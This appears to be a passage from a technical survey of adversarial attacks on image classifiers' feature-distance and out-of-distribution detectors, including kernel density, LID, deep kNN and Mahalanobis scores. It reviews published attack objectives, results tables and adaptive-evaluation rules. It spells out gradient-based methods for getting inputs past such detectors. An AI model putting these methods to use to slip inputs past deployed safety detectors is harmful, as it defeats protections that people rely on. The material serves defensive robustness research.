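Huang and colleagues support their explanation with a correlation of 0.96, across nine PointNet models, between class separation and average accuracy under attack. They measured separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares a feature's average distance to its own class with its average distance to the nearest other class. But four of the nine models are versions of 3D-ANC with the ETF layer, so the correlation could largely reflect the difference between models with that layer and models without it. The accuracies also come from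 the same non-adaptive attacks.

*CCAR* (2026) argues that the simplex is the wrong shape for a defence because a simplex ETF spreads information about each class across all the feature dimensions. Its training method instead penalizes features outside a block-shaped pattern, which leaves some regions of the feature space nearly inactive. These regions are supposed to absorb adversarial perturbations. Random noise would partly fall into them, but an attacker who follows the gradient can choose pixel changes that mainly affect the active dimensions. The nearly inactive regions might be more useful to a detector than to the classifier. A detector could treat any activity there as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution, much as ViM treats the residual, and the attacker would have to suppress that activity while also moving the features towards a class.

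## How earlier feature-distance detectors were broken

Researchers designed most early feature-distance detectors to catch adversarial examples, which are images of known classes that an attacker has altered so that the classifier mislabels them. Between 2017 and 2022, other researchers evaded these detectors, including several that had survived an adaptive attack by their designers.

These breaks matter for OOD detection because both kinds of detector use largely the same scores. Adversarial-example detectors also measure how densely training features surround an input, or how far away its nearest neighbours are, and compare the result with a threshold. An attacker who can push an altered photograph of a dog past that threshold can use the same gradient-based method on an OOD input such as an X-ray. The X-ray only has to pass the detector, while the dog photograph must also get a wrong label,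 and these two aims may conflict. However, the X-ray may start further from every cluster, so the early breaks show that attackers can optimize against such scores but not how large a perturbation an OOD image needs.

### Kernel density on the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface and that adversarial perturbations push images off it. When the network assigns an input to class $t$, their detector measures how densely the training features of that class surround it:

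$$K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\big(-\lVert h(x)-h(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

$X_t$ contains the training images of class $t$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how far each image's contribution to the density extends. The detector flags inputs with low density.

Feinman and colleagues recognized that density might fail for an adversarial example very close to the wrong class's features, so they added a second statistic, which measures how much the network's predictions vary when dropout randomly switches off some of its units. A simple classifier combining both statistics reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on SVHN and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. All the attacks in these tests were oblivious. In one experiment, the density under the wrong class rose as an iterative attack on MNIST digits took more steps, which was an early sign of the weakness.

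Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these two statistics as separate detectors. Their basic attack looks for a small change that moves an image into a chosen class $t$:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\,-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z$ are the logits. The loss stops falling once the target's logit leads all others by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake.

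On CIFAR-10, this attack defeated the density detector without taking it into account. In 80% of cases, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original image. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images, but they used a different version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which changes as few pixels as possible, and a less accurate network (82.6% against 91.5%). Whether density falls therefore depends on the attack and the network, so a detector can't rely on it.

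The density detector did catch the basic attack on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner added it to the objective:

$$\min_{x'}\ \lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\,\big(\ell(x')+\max(-\log K(x')-\tau,\ 0)\big).$$

They set $\tau$ to the median of $-\log K$ over the training images, so the new term vanishes once the altered digit lies in a denser region than half of the training digits. They ran the basic attack first and started the full objective from its result. These images got past the detector, but the average Euclidean change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. To save time, they estimated the density from only 100 random training images. The attack needed no larger change when the attacker had 5% of the training data and the defender had built the detector from the other 95%.

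The logarithm in this objective is important. Differentiating it with respect to the features gives

$$\nabla_h\log K=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,h(x_i)-h\Big),\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp(-\lVert h-h(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2)}{K}.$$

Each step moves the features towards an average of the class's training features that gives nearby ones more weight. In a collapsed network, those training features nearly coincide, so this becomes the class-mean attack. The gradient of $K$ equals the gradient of $\log K$ multiplied by $K$, so it vanishes when $K$ rounds to zero. This happens in 32-bit arithmetic for an input 11 bandwidths from every training feature, where each term of $K$ is below $10^{-52}$. An OOD image could easily start that far out, and a researcher who optimized the raw density might wrongly conclude that the detector was robust. An attacker avoids the problem by computing $\log K$ directly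 from the squared distances.

The dropout statistic was harder to defeat. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a single function that combined the classifier and the detector, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced this to the statistic's dependence on class probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude and make the objective hard to optimize. They then fixed several random dropout patterns and averaged the basic loss over the resulting networks, which fooled the detector 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average change was about five times larger than without the detector, but still imperceptible. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. They did not attack the classifier that combines dropout with density.

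The ten detectors also included a forerunner of the residual score. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial examples vary more than natural images along the principal components where natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner confirmed the effect on MNIST but traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always black in natural digits and slightly grey in altered ones. The last 74 components accounted for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training images. An attacker can evade the detector on MNIST by changing only the leading components, and on CIFAR-10 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference. Another detector applied principal component analysis to hidden layers, and its first stage caught 56% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images while flagging 40% of the natural ones.

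### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that density misses something about an input's surroundings. They drew a natural and an adversarial point that had the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance, the same average distance to those neighbours and the same kernel density. What differed was how quickly the number of neighbours grew with distance. In a space of $m$ dimensions, doubling a ball's radius multiplies its volume by $2^m$, so the growth rate reveals the local dimension. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances $r_1\le\dots\le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

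$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\Big)^{-1}.$$

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated dimension is 1.7. If they are at 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is 10.5. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have high estimates, as in the second case, because an adversarial example sits slightly off the surface of natural images and its neighbours come from more than one class, so they span more dimensions.

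The detector calculates this number at each layer, using neighbours from a random batch of training images. A logistic regression, trained on natural, noisy and adversarial images, then uses these numbers to classify the input as adversarial or not. Across five attacks and three datasets, the detector generally outperformed earlier measures, including kernel density. Ma and colleagues presented the measure mainly as a way to characterize adversarial examples, not as a complete defence. They also tested an adaptive attack that added a penalty for high dimensionality to Carlini and Wagner's objective, and it never succeeded.

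Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined that failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attack placed no hard limit on the size of the change, so it should always have succeeded, and a success rate of 0% meant that the search had got stuck. The dimensionality estimate depends on an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The gradient treats the current neighbours as fixed, although the best solution usually has different ones, so the search produced images that either kept their correct label or still had a suspicious dimensionality.

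Athalye and colleagues left the detector out of the attack objective instead of repairing the gradient. This oblivious attack required the classifier to assign a wrong label with high confidence, and it could change each pixel by at most 0.015, or about 4/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector rated 97% of the altered images benign, compared with 98% of unmodified test images.

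A likely reason is that high confidence pushes the features well past the boundary between two classes, so that most of their neighbours belong to the target class, as they would for a natural image. Ma and colleagues had tested low-confidence examples, which stop just across the boundary, and had left the effect of confidence to future work. In OOD detection, an oblivious attack, where the attacker knows nothing about the detector, may therefore be enough. If the attack gives an X-ray a very confident label, it may already have moved the features far enough to pass as in-distribution.

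### Deep nearest neighbours

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel proposed Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, a classifier intended to be more robust and easier to interpret. It searches for neighbours at every layer. To compute credibility, it counts the neighbours that disagree with the majority label and compares that count with the counts for a held-out calibration set. Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack had little success.

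Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the method with 75 neighbours per layer and attacked it on MNIST, where its clean accuracy was 98.8%. They compared the earlier attack, which matches the first-layer features of a single image, with one that sums their soft count of neighbours over all layers. With a per-pixel budget of 0.2, accuracy was 88.9% under the earlier attack and 17.4% under the soft-count attack. At 0.3, the soft-count attack reduced accuracy to 0%. When they allowed both attacks an average Euclidean change of about 3.4, accuracy was 50.0% under the earlier attack and 0.6% under the new one.

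A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw pixels was much more robust under the 0.2 per-pixel limit, with accuracy falling only from 95.7% to 85.1%. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that a per-pixel limit is a poor fit for a classifier based on Euclidean distance. Amplification by the network is probably another factor. When the comparison uses pixels, a perturbation can change an image's distance to any training image by at most the perturbation's length, but a network can amplify the perturbation many times before the neighbour search begins. In the deep version, the attacked digits still had mostly correct neighbours at the first layer, but almost all their neighbours at the last layer came from the wrong class.

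Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 still catches most of the attacked digits, but it lowers accuracy on clean digits to 91.2%, which is poor for MNIST. It misses 28% of the adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 0.2 and 43% of those with a budget of 0.3. Sitawarin and Wagner did not design the attack to raise credibility, and they expected more iterations or more target neighbours to help, so 28% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve at a budget of 0.2. Both budgets are large (0.2 is 51/255), so the experiment is weak evidence about small changes to colour photographs.

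### Matching natural inputs at every layer

Each of these attacks required studying one detector and finding a way around it. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, looked for an attack that would work on many detectors without modification. They noted that most detectors rely on attacked and natural inputs having different distributions in the network's hidden layers. Their statistical indistinguishability attack therefore alters a whole batch of images so that its features have nearly the same distribution at every layer as those of a set of natural images.

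They measure the difference between two sets with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity between two inputs at layer $i$ that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 with distance:

$$k_i(x,z)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert F_i(x)-F_i(z)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\Big),$$

where $F_i$ gives the features at that layer. The squared discrepancy between sets $A$ and $B$ is the average similarity within $A$, plus the average similarity within $B$, minus twice the average similarity between them. If both sets come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. Every step is differentiable, so the attacker can minimize

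$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\ X_0+\Delta)+\sum_j L(x_j+\delta_j,\ T_j)$$

over all the perturbations $\Delta$ at once. $X_0$ holds the starting images, $X_g$ is a random set of natural images that the network assigns to the target classes, and $L$ is the classification loss for the target label $T_j$. Kaya and colleagues altered 250 images at a time with 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.03 per pixel value.

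The attack needed the sum over layers to evade detectors at every layer. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, matching only the penultimate features fooled SAMMD, a detector that examines a set of images at that layer. SAMMD detected three standard attacks every time from sets of 30 to 50 images, but it flagged only 1% of sets of 100 images from this attack. Detectors at most of the earlier layers still flagged between 80% and 100% of the sets. Matching every layer cut the detection rate to between 0% and 3% at each layer, while 97% of the altered images got their target label. A much larger weight $\gamma$ made the images even harder to detect, but only 58% of them got their target label.

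Kaya and colleagues also tried Sabour and colleagues' feature matching, with one guide image for each altered image. Even when they matched all layers, a detector at the best layer flagged every set of altered images. Images that are close at one layer may be far apart at another. For ship and horse photographs, the rank correlation between distances at layers 2 and 5 was 0.77, but between layers 2 and 14 it was 0.16. The distribution-matching attack can use different neighbours at different layers. The nearest natural image to one altered candle was an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie, its target class, at layer 17. An attacker who alters an X-ray to match one photograph's features could face the same difficulty with a multi-layer OOD detector, and could avoid it by letting the neighbours differ between layers.

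The attack also worked on detectors that score one image at a time. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an FPR95 of 95% and a partial AUROC of 0.50. The partial AUROC covers only false positive rates below 20% and is rescaled so that a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | What it examines | FPR95, PGD | FPR95, matching attack | Partial AUROC, PGD | Partial AUROC, matching attack |
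|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | penultimate features | 40% | 95% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| I-Defender | Gaussian mixtures on penultimate features | 34% | 92% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Odds test | how logits respond to noise | 56% | 88% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| JTLA | nearest neighbours at every layer | 83% | 90% | 0.62 | 0.60 |

With SAMMD, this makes five published detectors of adversarial examples. Kaya and colleagues report that the designers of three of them had tested adaptive attacks and claimed security, apparently those of SAMMD, the odds test and JTLA. The claim that the attack reduces detection to near chance fits kernel density and SAMMD best. The odds test kept some ability to separate the two groups, and JTLA was already weak against ordinary PGD, so the new attack made little difference to it. (JTLA did much better against another standard attack, with a partial AUROC above 0.9.)

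An attacker with only a held-out copy of the network was less successful. Kaya and colleagues computed the perturbations on one ResNet-50 and submitted the images to another, which gave 46% of them the target label. The best layer's detector flagged 84% of sets of 100 images. Detection also improved when the defender had many attacked images. Given 2,000 of them, half to tune its kernel and half for the test, SAMMD detected the white-box attack 78% of the time.

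The experiments that start from OOD images are the most relevant here. ReAct is an OOD detector that caps the penultimate features at an upper limit and then computes an energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Its FPR95 was 19% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with SVHN house numbers as OOD inputs. Kaya and colleagues perturbed the house numbers by at most 0.01 per pixel value, less than 3/255, using CIFAR-10 images as the natural set to match. FPR95 rose to 95%, so the detector accepted house numbers as often as CIFAR-10 photographs. This result covers only one network and one OOD source. The attack did not need a special objective for ReAct.

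They also attacked systems that detect changes in a stream of inputs. One detector used features from an ImageNet network to compare photographs of Boeing 737s and 747s. With 100 images of each, it detected the switch between them every time. After the attack on the 747s, it never detected the switch, even with 300. Detection of simulated snow on small ImageNet pictures fell from 100% to 0%.

### Rules for adaptive evaluation

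In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported breaking thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including the network with preset class centres. The designers of all thirteen had attempted adaptive evaluations. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack strategy would have worked against every defence, and concluded that researchers cannot automate adaptive attacks and must tune them carefully to each defence.

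An evaluation should therefore attack the detector itself. Carlini and Wagner recommend using a strong iterative attack to minimize a differentiable function that is lowest when the image fools the classifier and the detector treats it as natural. For an OOD input, the evaluator can drop the part that targets the classifier. If some step of the detector has no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real step in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation only in the backward pass. Using the approximation in both passes worked far worse or not at all. For a detector that counts neighbours, the evaluator could use the exact count in the forward pass and the sigmoid's slope in the backward pass.

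The evaluator should also check that the gradients aren't misleading. Athalye and colleagues list these warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no budget fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds successful inputs where gradient search finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

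The no-budget test is especially clear for OOD detection because an attacker with no limit on pixel changes can turn the X-ray into any photograph the detector accepts. A success rate below 100% must therefore mean that the search failed on some inputs. The confidence-calibrated classifier that Sehwag and colleagues attacked in 2019 showed this sign.

The need for tuning conflicts with Kaya and colleagues' hope for a standard attack. They offer theirs as a reliable benchmark, and a detector that fails it is certainly weak, but one that survives may still be weak. The odds test kept a partial AUROC of 0.65 under the general attack, although Tramèr and colleagues had already designed a dedicated attack on it. Athalye and colleagues likewise point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, while its designer has to argue that no attack will succeed. They also advise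 running a new adaptive attack whenever the designer modifies the defence.

Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report a detector's false positive rate along with its detection rate, ideally at a false positive rate of 1%, and to test it on more than MNIST. The kernel density detector, for example, forced attackers to make much larger changes to MNIST digits but was useless on CIFAR-10.

Work from 2025 and 2026 follows these rules unevenly. Borji optimized directly against the Mahalanobis detector, but Huang and colleagues reported no adaptive attack on their point-cloud defence, and nobody appears to have tested Liu and Qin's NCI score with one yet. The standard attack in *HALO* was enough to show that the relative Mahalanobis score is weak, but surviving that attack would not show that a score is robust.

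*GradID* (2025) also uses intrinsic dimension, but measures it on the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Its hypothesis is that these gradients have consistently different dimensions for natural and adversarial inputs. Ma and colleagues had a similar hypothesis about features, which held for the attacks they tried but not for high-confidence ones. A convincing test of *GradID* would include high-confidence examples and an attack that optimizes the gradient dimension directly.

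## Measured losses of out-of-distribution detectors under attack

Most of the broken detectors described so far were designed to detect altered photographs of known classes. Four studies from 2020 to 2026 report results for the scores that OOD detectors use. Two of them attacked the detector's own score with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. On CIFAR images, both lowered the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector to below chance. The other two studies are by Lorenz and colleagues, who attacked only the classifier, and Borji, who altered familiar images until people could no longer recognize them.

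### The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector

The full detector of Lee and colleagues combines scores from several layers. At each layer $\ell$ it computes $M_\ell(x)$, the negated Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, and a logistic regression turns these scores into one number:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)+b)}}.$$

The detector accepts $x$ if $p(x)$ is above a threshold. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked $p$. They fitted the logistic regression on 1,000 in-distribution and 1,000 OOD images, then attacked test images of both kinds with PGD. Each attack took ten steps of 1/255 from a random start and changed each pixel value by at most 1/255. Every step computed $p$ from all the layers and raised the loss, which was $-\log(1-p)$ for an OOD image and $-\log p$ for an in-distribution image.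 This pushed $p$ up for OOD images and down for in-distribution images.

The weighted sum is $s=\sum_\ell\alpha_\ell M_\ell+b$, and the gradients of the two losses are $p\,\nabla s$ and $-(1-p)\,\nabla s$. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the positive factors $p$ and $1-p$ do not affect the step, and the attack raises or lowers $s$. The exception is when one of the factors rounds to zero, which would stall the attack on images that the detector classifies with extreme confidence. An attacker can avoid this by using $\nabla s$ directly. Each $M_\ell$ uses the nearest class at its own layer, so different layers may pull the features towards different classes.

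The attack leaves out the detector's preprocessing, which shifts each test image slightly towards its nearest class. Chen and colleagues chose the size of this shift from values between 0 and 0.004, so it could be as large as the attacker's whole budget of 1/255 (about 0.0039). On an attacked in-distribution image, the shift may undo part of the perturbation. An attack that differentiated through the preprocessing would probably do more damage. Smaller steps might too, since the attack's step size of 1/255 equals the whole budget. The measured losses are therefore lower bounds on what a white-box attacker could achieve.

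Chen and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. They averaged the results over six OOD sets, mostly scenes, textures and house numbers. The table gives each figure in percent, before and after the attack.

| Training data | Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 88.53 → 32.54 | 31.01 → 89.75 |
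| CIFAR-10 | Highest class probability | 91.61 → 10.34 | 51.67 → 99.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | ODIN | 93.92 → 28.45 | 25.76 → 93.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 70.85 → 17.92 | 53.75 → 95.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | Highest class probability | 71.89 → 2.39 | 81.72 → 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 83.63 → 21.02 | 58.84 → 98.87 |
| Traffic signs | Mahalanobis | 98.29 → 70.45 | 1.31 → 100.00 |
| Traffic signs | Highest class probability | 98.45 → 73.27 | 1.13 → 97.59 |
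| Traffic signs | ODIN | 98.81 → 75.41 | 1.42 → 75.94 |

An AUROC of 32.54% means that in about two-thirds of pairs, the detector rated the attacked OOD image as more in-distribution than the attacked in-distribution image. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to 5.90% on CIFAR-10 and 26.37% on traffic signs. At 4/255, it was 1.05% and 7.82%, so the detector ranked almost every pair in the wrong order.

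On traffic signs, the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 reached 100% while its AUROC was still 70.45%. FPR95 is measured at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and in this test the attacker had altered those images too. Suppose a test has 20 in-distribution and 10 OOD images, and the attack makes two of the in-distribution images score below every OOD image while the other 18 still score above them all. A threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 must then accept all ten OOD images, so FPR95 is 100%, although the AUROC is still 90%. A threshold fixed on clean data would accept fewer OOD images and reject more in-distribution ones, so this study's FPR95 figures don't show how many OOD images would pass a deployed detector.

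Attacking both in-distribution and OOD inputs closes the gap between them from both sides. Chen and colleagues did not report the two attacks separately, so the table does not show how much of the loss came from OOD images that moved into the accepted region. The results also come from a single run with fixed random seeds, although a drop of 56 points is too large for the seed to explain.

On the two CIFAR datasets, the Mahalanobis detector kept a higher AUROC under attack than the detector based on the highest class probability. Some of that advantage may come from the attack's omission of the Mahalanobis detector's preprocessing step, which the simpler detector doesn't have. A network trained to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images reached an AUROC of 98.54% on clean CIFAR-10 tests but only 25.13% under attack. This led Chen and colleagues to propose ALOE, a method that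 trains on attacked versions of both in-distribution and outside images.

### A large vision transformer

The DenseNet was a small network trained from scratch, and its clean AUROC could have been higher. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), Stanislav Fort attacked a much stronger system based on ViT-L/16, a large vision transformer pretrained on a much larger collection of images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The task was to tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. People reach an AUROC of about 96% on this task, and the transformer's Mahalanobis score reached 97.98%.

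Fort attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images, the OOD inputs, and left the CIFAR-100 images unchanged. Each attack took 30 sign steps of 0.0003 on the detector's score, without clipping the perturbation to a budget. After every step he recorded the score and the largest change to any pixel value, then interpolated to find each image's score at a change of exactly 1/255.

He ran the same attack on the highest class probability, the relative Mahalanobis score and a detector built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The CLIP detector compares an image with the names of the in-distribution and OOD classes, and it needs no training images. The table shows AUROC in percent.

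| Score | OOD images | No attack | Attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | CIFAR-10 | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | below 10 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.40 | 34.47 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.19 | 43.22 |

A higher clean AUROC gave the plain Mahalanobis score little protection against attack. House numbers look much less like CIFAR-100 than CIFAR-10 images do, and the score separated them from CIFAR-100 almost perfectly before the attack. After the attack, however, their AUROC was lower than that of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. A clean image's distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to how many pixels an attacker must change, or by how much.

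The attacks were much less effective at the original image resolution. The transformer expects 384×384 images, so the system enlarges each 32×32 CIFAR image before scoring it. The figures in the table come from attacks on the enlarged image. When Fort attacked the 32×32 image instead, with the same limit of 1/255, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11% and the relative score's AUROC to 90.13%.

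The linear approximation explains much of this. A sign step of size $\epsilon$ changes the score by about $\epsilon\sum_j|g_j|$, where $g_j$ is the gradient for pixel value $j$. If the attacker can edit only the small image, each of its pixel values controls a block of about 144 values in the large one, which all move together. Each block then contributes about $\epsilon\,|\sum_j g_j|$, in which positive and negative gradients cancel. An attack on the small image is roughly a restricted version of the attack on the large one, so it can't do better. A deployed system benefits from this only if it doesn't accept large images directly, because otherwise the attacker can skip the enlargement.

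### Whether the relative score is more robust

Fort concluded that the relative score was significantly more robust and recommended using it. With 128 attacked images, an AUROC has a sampling error of roughly two to three points, so chance cannot explain the 30-point difference between the two scores on CIFAR-10. The relative score also did better on other networks at a resolution of 224×224. After the attack, the AUROC on ViT-L/16 was 56.14% for the plain score and 69.82% for the relative score, and on a hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer it was 54.94% and 68.53%.

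The relative score may be harder to attack because it cancels the many feature directions that have nothing to do with class. ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features, so a Gaussian model predicts a squared distance of about 1,024 for an in-distribution image, and Fort's in-distribution distances peaked near 1,000. The attack moved one aeroplane picture from about 2,800 to about 600, which is closer to a class mean than a typical in-distribution image. An attacker can get that close partly by shrinking deviations in the directions unrelated to class, which doesn't help against the relative score.

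However, the attack was weak in a way that could favour the relative score. Each step is 0.0003, so a pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the 1/255 limit after about 13 steps. Some of the 442,368 pixel values almost certainly do, so Fort's interpolation stops each image at about step 13, when many other values have moved back and forth and are still far from the limit. PGD would clip the values that had reached the limit and keep moving the rest. The relative score is a difference between two large distances, so its gradient may also change direction more often, and attacking it may take more steps.

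The other two comparisons give the relative score less support. On house numbers, its advantage under attack shrank to nine points. On the small images, it lost 6.98 points while the plain score lost 4.87, but Fort's plot uses only 32 images, too few to reliably measure a difference of two or three points. The formula also gives no reason to expect strong protection, because with 100 classes the attacker has to control at most 99 numbers.

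The relative score was harder to attack with about a dozen unclipped sign steps on large images, but nearby images that fool the detector may still exist. Running clipped PGD on both scores at the same budget, with several hundred steps and random restarts, would test this directly. If the gap remained, that would support the cancellation argument. The no-budget test described earlier would also show whether the search had failed.

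Fort also averaged the scores of the two 224×224 networks and attacked the average. Under this attack, the AUROC was 68.67% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 78.64% for the relative one. The paper lists the relative score's loss as 9.05 points, but its AUROC figures give 19.05. An attack on the average must shift the features of both networks at once, which adds equations as extra layers do. But the average is still a single differentiable score, and Fort used no more attack steps than before, so these gains could also shrink under a longer attack.

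### Sixteen detectors and an attacker who ignores them

A 2024 ICML workshop study by Lorenz and colleagues covers far more detectors, sixteen in all. Four are feature-geometry scores, and the others mostly use the classifier's outputs, sometimes after trimming or rescaling the features.

Lorenz and colleagues altered in-distribution test images to make the classifier mislabel them, and then measured whether each detector scored the altered images as less familiar than the clean ones. They used four attacks:

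- PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet.
- FGSM, which takes a single sign step, with the same budgets.
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest Euclidean change that alters the label.
- Masked PGD, which changes one random patch without a limit, and so leaves a visible mark.

The table gives AUROC in percent, with the altered images in the role of the OOD set.

| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
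|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 84.48 | 79.60 | 99.95 | 49.18 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.70 | 85.75 | 95.23 | 65.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.18 | 85.84 | 55.74 | 58.09 |
| ViM | 56.83 | 84.92 | 5.16 | 59.88 |
| Highest class probability | 43.62 | 86.85 | 4.08 | 60.76 |

The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18 and the ImageNet network was a ResNet-50. Lorenz and colleagues judged all sixteen detectors inadequate but considered the two Mahalanobis scores partially robust, and suggested that the covariance matrix was the reason.

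The Mahalanobis score's success against PGD on ImageNet seems to depend on a side effect of that attack. PGD keeps raising the classification loss after the label has changed, which probably pushes the features far past the wrong class's mean. This overshoot increases the distance score, which makes the attacked images easier to detect. It also raises the familiarity rating through ViM's logit term, which would explain why ViM rated nearly all the attacked images as more familiar than the clean ones. DeepFool stops just across the boundary between two classes, so it doesn't overshoot, and the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.95% to 49.18%, about chance. An attacker can also remove the overshoot by adding the distance to the loss.

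*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) calls it weak evidence when a detector catches an attack that ignores it, and the paper's experiments illustrate why. It tests a score based on how stable a prediction is under small perturbations. Against ordinary PGD, the score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 83% at 2/255 and 73% at 8/255. As the attack's objective gave more weight to stability, detection collapsed, though the attack also fooled the classifier less often.

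Chen and colleagues evaluated the same kind of altered image but argue that the detector should accept it, because a slightly altered photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack on the classifier at 1/255 cut accuracy from 94.08% to 25.38%, and the Mahalanobis detector rejected 7.13% of the altered images, close to the 5% of clean images that it rejects by design. Chen and colleagues treat this low rate as correct, whereas Lorenz and colleagues would treat it as a failure. A high detection rate in Lorenz and colleagues' study is therefore not evidence of robustness as Chen and colleagues define it.

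*Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares detectors on CIFAR-10, including networks trained with detection in mind. The nearest-neighbour detector KNN+ did well on clean images but degraded significantly under several attacks. CIDER, which trains for compact, widely separated classes, had an average FPR95 of 68.40% over six OOD sets when paired with a Mahalanobis score. Training for compact clusters did not make the detector reliable in this comparison, which is consistent with the MMC result.

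### Familiar images changed beyond recognition

Borji's July 2026 preprint directly attacks a Mahalanobis detector, but the attack sets a minimum size for the change to the image instead of a maximum, and the classifier must still label the image correctly. Each of the attack's 60 steps lowers the classification loss. If the image comes too close to the original, the attack pushes it back out to the required distance, which was about 12 in the detection experiments on CIFAR-10.

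The altered images count as unfamiliar only because people cannot recognize them. In a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements, people correctly named 85% of the clean images, 9% of the images altered by a distance of 12, and 8% of the images altered by random noise of the same length. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The pilot is small, but the drop is much too large to be explained by who took part.

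Borji set the Mahalanobis detector's threshold to reject 5% of clean images and varied the weight $\lambda$ of the distance term in the attack's loss. He ran the experiment on a ResNet-18 and on a small vision transformer, which he trained from scratch to 83.2% accuracy. The table shows the percentage of images for which each network kept the original label and the percentage its detector flagged.

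| Weight $\lambda$ | ResNet-18, label kept | ResNet-18, flagged | Transformer, label kept | Transformer, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 93 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 97 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 17 | 0 |

A second detector, fitted on different images, flagged the same share on the ResNet-18 and differed by only one percentage point on the transformer. The detector caught every altered image on the ResNet-18 when the attack did not try to evade it, but missed 57% on the transformer. The transformer also had a narrower range of weights that evaded the detector and kept the label. At $\lambda=0.03$ the attack failed to keep the label on about two-thirds of the images, although a weight thirty times smaller was enough to evade the detector.

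The nearest-neighbour score, which compares only the directions of feature vectors, flagged none of the altered images even at $\lambda=0$, apparently because the attack had left their directions close to those of the training images. Borji also repeated the attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which still classified 45% of images correctly under ordinary PGD. With $\lambda=0.001$, detection again fell from 100% to 0%, and the network's predicted labels did not change.

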